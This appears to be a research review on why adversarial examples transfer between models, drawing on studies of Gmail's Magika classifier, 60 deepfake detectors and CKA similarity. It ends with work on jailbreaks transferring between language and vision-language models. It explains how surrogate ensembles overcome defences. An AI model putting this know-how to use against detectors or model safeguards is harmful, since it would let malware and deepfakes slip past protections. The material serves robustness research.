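Seeds, learning algorithms and training data all change decision boundaries, but most studies vary only one of them, and each uses its own data and attack. Comparing their results therefore can't show which factor matters most for transfer. Two recent studies come closer to a direct comparison. One retrained a classifier that Google used in Gmail, and the other trained 60 deepfake detectors covering every combination of three properties.

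### Retraining a file-type classifier

Magika is a neural network that identifies file types. Gmail used it to choose a malware scanner for each attachment based on its type, so a wrong label could send a malicious file to the wrong scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) measured how well adversarial examples transfer between copies of this network. They tested 1,130 files of 113 types and limited how many of the network's 1,536 input bytes each perturbation could change.

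Changing 10 bytes produced a wrong label about 90% of the time when the examples were made with the deployed weights, which Google had published, and 35% of the time when they were made with a single retrained copy. The real gap may be larger, because the paper reports elsewhere that five bytes were enough to reach 90% with the deployed weights.

This drop could include three effects, although the paper attributes it only to "a different seed". The copies differed in the order of the training data as well as in their initial weights. They may also have learned from a different sample, since the researchers assume an attacker who has similar data but not Google's exact training set, and they collected 20 million files of their own to train the copies.

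Attacking even one additional copy at the same time helped noticeably, and with enough copies the examples worked almost as well as those made on the target itself. If chance placed each copy's boundary independently of the others, fooling many copies would not make an example more likely to fool the next one. The copies evidently share much of their boundary, and an attack on many of them relies less on the irregularities of any one. Katzir and Elovici's claim that chance makes boundaries unpredictable therefore fits an attacker with one copy much better than an attacker with hundreds.

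Examples made on a single surrogate transferred even less often when the target had a different architecture, and using surrogates with several architectures recovered some of the loss. The paper plots these results but gives no rates to compare with the 35%. All the architectures were convolutional networks with one to four convolutional layers, so the comparison provides little evidence about larger changes, such as replacing a convolutional network with a transformer.

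Nasr and colleagues also tried to make the published copy a bad surrogate by training it so that its loss gradients pointed in different directions from the private copy's. This reduced transfer from the published copy, as the gradient explanation predicts, but an attacker could overcome the defence by training more surrogates in the same way. Changing which parts of a file the network reads also made transfer much harder at first, but with enough surrogates the success rate rose above 90% again.

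The defence Google deployed worked better. It scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the network reads them, both in training and in use. Nasr and colleagues report that even an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Their transfer test used 512 surrogates trained with other keys and seeds. Each key rearranges the input differently, so changing the same byte affects each network's input differently. As a result, the surrogates' boundaries predict the target's poorly.

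Some of the remaining errors may not come from transfer, since changing many bytes at random also causes mistakes. The defence does not protect against an attacker who obtains the private weights.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector labels a picture of a face as real or manipulated. Mamede and colleagues trained one detector for each combination of these properties:

- the backbone, or main network, which was one of three convolutional networks or three transformers;
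- the pretraining, which was either on ImageNet or on face recognition;
- the training set, which contained swapped faces, re-enacted expressions, wholly synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four.

Two attacks perturbed 2,000 manipulated images by up to 8/255 per pixel value so that a surrogate would label them real. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the surrogates.

The researchers matched the pairs they compared, because pairs that share a backbone may also differ from the rest in other ways. In one comparison, the surrogates are the detectors pretrained on ImageNet and trained on swapped faces, and the targets are those pretrained on face recognition and trained on edited faces. Each set has six detectors, one per backbone, which gives 36 pairs. Six of the pairs share a backbone and 30 do not, and the difference between the two groups' average success rates is one estimate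 of how much a shared backbone raises the success rate. The final figure is the average of 90 such estimates.

The table gives the increase in success rate, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. "Family" means that both networks are convolutional or both are transformers. The family comparison leaves out pairs with the same backbone.

| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
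|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Training data | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Family | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

Each factor that the two detectors shared made transfer more likely, but the ranking of the factors depended on the attack. Under AutoAttack, the backbone mattered most and training data barely mattered, while under CW-EOT, pretraining and training data both had larger estimated effects than the backbone. The changes between attacks in the first three rows are statistically significant. It is less certain whether pretraining matters more than training data under CW-EOT, because the two intervals overlap and the paper does not test that difference.

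None of the groups was consistently better as a surrogate than as a target. For example, transfer from transformers to convolutional networks differed from transfer in the other direction by 2.3 points under AutoAttack and 0.9 under CW-EOT, and neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. Wu and colleagues found large asymmetries between individual networks, but the two results are compatible because gaps in opposite directions can cancel when averaged over a group.

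### Why the order depends on the attack

AutoAttack combines several standard attacks and searches for any perturbation within the budget that fools the surrogate. CW-EOT searches for one that still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise, and that pushes the image past the surrogate's boundary by a set margin.

Mamede and colleagues suggest that the attacks exploit different kinds of similarity between detectors. Two detectors with the same backbone may have boundaries with a similar local shape, while two with the same training data may rely on the same non-robust features even if their designs differ. The researchers did not measure gradients or features, so this is a hypothesis.

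It does agree with Crawford and colleagues' finding that random changes to an image rarely undo ordinary adversarial examples but undo most of those that exploit the quirks of one network. An attack that has to survive such changes should therefore depend more on patterns in the data and less on details of the backbone. But the two attacks also differ in their loss functions and in how far past the boundary they aim, and any of these differences could explain the result. Running CW-EOT without the random changes would help separate their effects.

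The small effect of training data under AutoAttack may also reflect a low baseline rate of transfer. The matched comparison for training data covers only pairs of detectors that differ in backbone, pretraining or both, because two detectors with the same backbone, pretraining and data would be the same detector. AutoAttack examples rarely transferred between such pairs, averaging 2 to 3% when the pretraining differed, so 3.2 points could be a large relative increase.

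### What the averages hide

Success rates averaged over all surrogates were 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT, but individual pairs often differed widely from these averages. Under AutoAttack, pairs with the same backbone averaged between 21 and 32%, depending on the backbone. Each target has 59 possible surrogates, nine of which share its backbone. If those nine average 26%, the other 50 must average about 4% to bring the overall rate to 7.2%. An attacker's chance of success is therefore much higher than the overall average if they guess the backbone correctly, and lower if they don't.

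Sharing training data does not guarantee high transfer either. The largest training set contained all the edited faces, yet adversarial examples made with CW-EOT transferred at a rate of 13 to 14% between detectors trained on that set and detectors trained only on edited faces. The corresponding rates for the other three types of manipulation were 24 to 34%.

Success rates are much higher when only one of the eligible surrogates has to produce a version of the image that fools the target. Mamede and colleagues call this measure an oracle because it assumes that the attacker always picks the right version. Their strict oracle excludes surrogates that share the target's backbone or all of its manipulated training images. Its mean success rate was 29.7% with AutoAttack, 62.6% with CW-EOT and 64.5% with both. When every detector except the target was eligible, the rate with both attacks was 96.4%.

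The 64.5% is the share of images for which at least one adversarial version fooled the target. For a target trained on one type of manipulation, the strict rule leaves 30 surrogates, and using two attacks with each gives 60 versions of every image. If their successes were independent, a success rate of only 1.7% per version would be enough to produce the 64.5%. They are surely not independent, but the calculation shows how much of the figure could come from the number of attempts. A real attacker would need feedback from the target, or permission to keep trying, to get the same result.

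"Strict" is also relative, because the eligible surrogates include detectors with the same pretraining as the target, and all 60 detectors learned from the same real images. Shared pretraining was one of the two most important factors under CW-EOT. The result still shows that a low average transfer rate is weak evidence of a robust target, because the surrogates may have been badly matched to it.

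### Network similarity as a predictor

If adversarial examples transfer better between well-matched networks, an attacker or defender might be able to predict transfer by measuring how similar two networks are. Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested this in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, using 20 convolutional networks and centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA takes a layer from each network and compares which images each layer represents as similar. A score of 1 means the two layers arrange the images in the same way, and the score for two networks is the average over their layers.

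The scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.57 and did not correlate consistently with transfer. For example, SqueezeNet was most similar to MNASNet, but the transfer rate for that pair was among the lowest. A second score that compared only layers at similar depths did not predict transfer any better.

Klause and Bunzel then trained a decision tree to predict each pair's transfer rate from its similarity score and the number of layers in each network. The table compares the tree's squared error with that of a rule that always predicts the average rate. A negative number means the tree did worse.

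| Attacks | Reduction in squared error | Predictions within 1 point of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, targeted | 99% | 96% |
| Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 98% | 91% |
| PGD and fast gradient sign, targeted | −6% | 4% |
| PGD and fast gradient sign, non-targeted | −19% | 1% |

The tree predicted transfer rates well for the black-box and Carlini–Wagner attacks, but those rates varied little across networks, with a standard deviation of only about 3 points. For the non-targeted gradient attacks, the standard deviation was 19 to 22 points, and the tree's predictions were worse than guessing the average.

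Even the successes may have little to do with similarity. The number of layers can identify the target network, and some networks were easier to fool than others regardless of the surrogate. On average, attacks fooled the largest RegNet 87% of the time and SqueezeNet 68% of the time. Because the researchers split the data by pairs, the tree could learn a target's vulnerability from some pairs and apply it to others. A stricter test would have held back every pair involving certain networks.

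The transfer rates are also puzzling. Most attacks transferred more than 90% of the time, although their direct success rate was about 87%, so the counts may include errors that did not come from the surrogate. The paper also reports a mean transfer rate of 46% for non-targeted PGD, even though it gives a range of 75 to 92% for individual networks.

Similarity on ordinary images could fail as a predictor for a more basic reason. CKA compares how two networks arrange whole sets of images, averaged over many layers, whereas transfer depends on where the target's boundary lies near one image. It also gives the same score in both directions, so it cannot explain why Klause and Bunzel found that examples made on small networks transferred better to large ones than the other way round. The similarity of loss gradients, measured at the images under attack, was a better predictor in *Why Does Little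 Robustness Help?*

### Why neither study ranks the three factors

The file-type and deepfake studies have nearly opposite gaps.

| Factor | File-type classifier | Deepfake detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Varied, but together with data order and perhaps the data sample | Fixed, with one training run per configuration |
| Architecture | Variants of one convolutional design | Six backbones, in every combination with the other factors |
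| Training data | No deliberate comparison | Five sets of manipulated images, with the same real images |

The deepfake study has no two detectors that differ only in their seed, so it lacks a baseline for the effect of chance in training. Suppose adversarial examples transferred 90% of the time between detectors with the same backbone, pretraining and data but different seeds. Chance would then matter little, and most of the failures between other pairs would come from deliberate differences. If the figure were 35%, as in the file-type study, chance alone would prevent most transfers. The published effects are compatible with both cases. The confidence intervals reflect variation between detectors but cannot show how much of it comes from chance in training.

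The effect of the backbone is also hard to separate from that of the initial weights. Each detector started from pretrained weights, so two detectors with the same backbone and pretraining began as almost the same network. This applies to the same-backbone pairs in 40 of the 90 matched settings. Some of the 22.3 points under AutoAttack may therefore come from shared starting weights rather than a shared design.

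The overlap is smaller for pretraining, where only 120 of the 870 matched settings involve two detectors with the same backbone. Even if shared weights had raised the success rate by the full 100 points in each of those settings, they would account for only 13.8 of the 21.3 points under CW-EOT. Pretraining on the same images or for the same task must therefore raise the success rate even when the networks have different designs.

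The comparison by Awad and colleagues has a similar limit. They chose pairs of networks to separate the effects of architecture, training method and network size, so their comparison does not address the seed or the training data.

Adding seeds to the deepfake study would take a lot of computation but would be feasible. With five seeds per configuration, the study would need 300 detectors and 1.2 million perturbed images instead of 240,000. A smaller experiment with two backbones, two training sets and five seeds would need only 20 detectors and would still include pairs that differ in only one of the three factors.

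Any ranking would still depend on how large a change the experimenter makes to each factor. Deleting one training image and replacing the whole dataset both change the data, and adding a layer and switching to a transformer both change the architecture. There is no common unit for comparing these changes with a change of seed. An experiment can show that one particular change of data moves the boundary more than one particular change of architecture, but not that data matter more than architecture in general.

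### Language models

Similar tests of language models use jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. None of these tests isolates the effect of the seed. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared all 380 ordered pairs of 20 openly available models. No pair with very similar internal representations had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Making one model more like another increased transfer between them. The models differed in size, data and design at once, so the comparison does not separate the effects of these factors. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) came closer to changing one factor at a time, in models that take both images and text. Sharing an image network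 or a language model was not enough for transfer. When two models had identical initial weights and one learned from extra data, transfer was partial, with harmfulness scores of 40 to 60% on the target, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model and 15% without an attack. Transfer also faded as a single model continued training on the same data. It disappeared when two identically initialised models went through different training stages, which Schaeffer and colleagues compare to starting the part that connects images to language from different weights.
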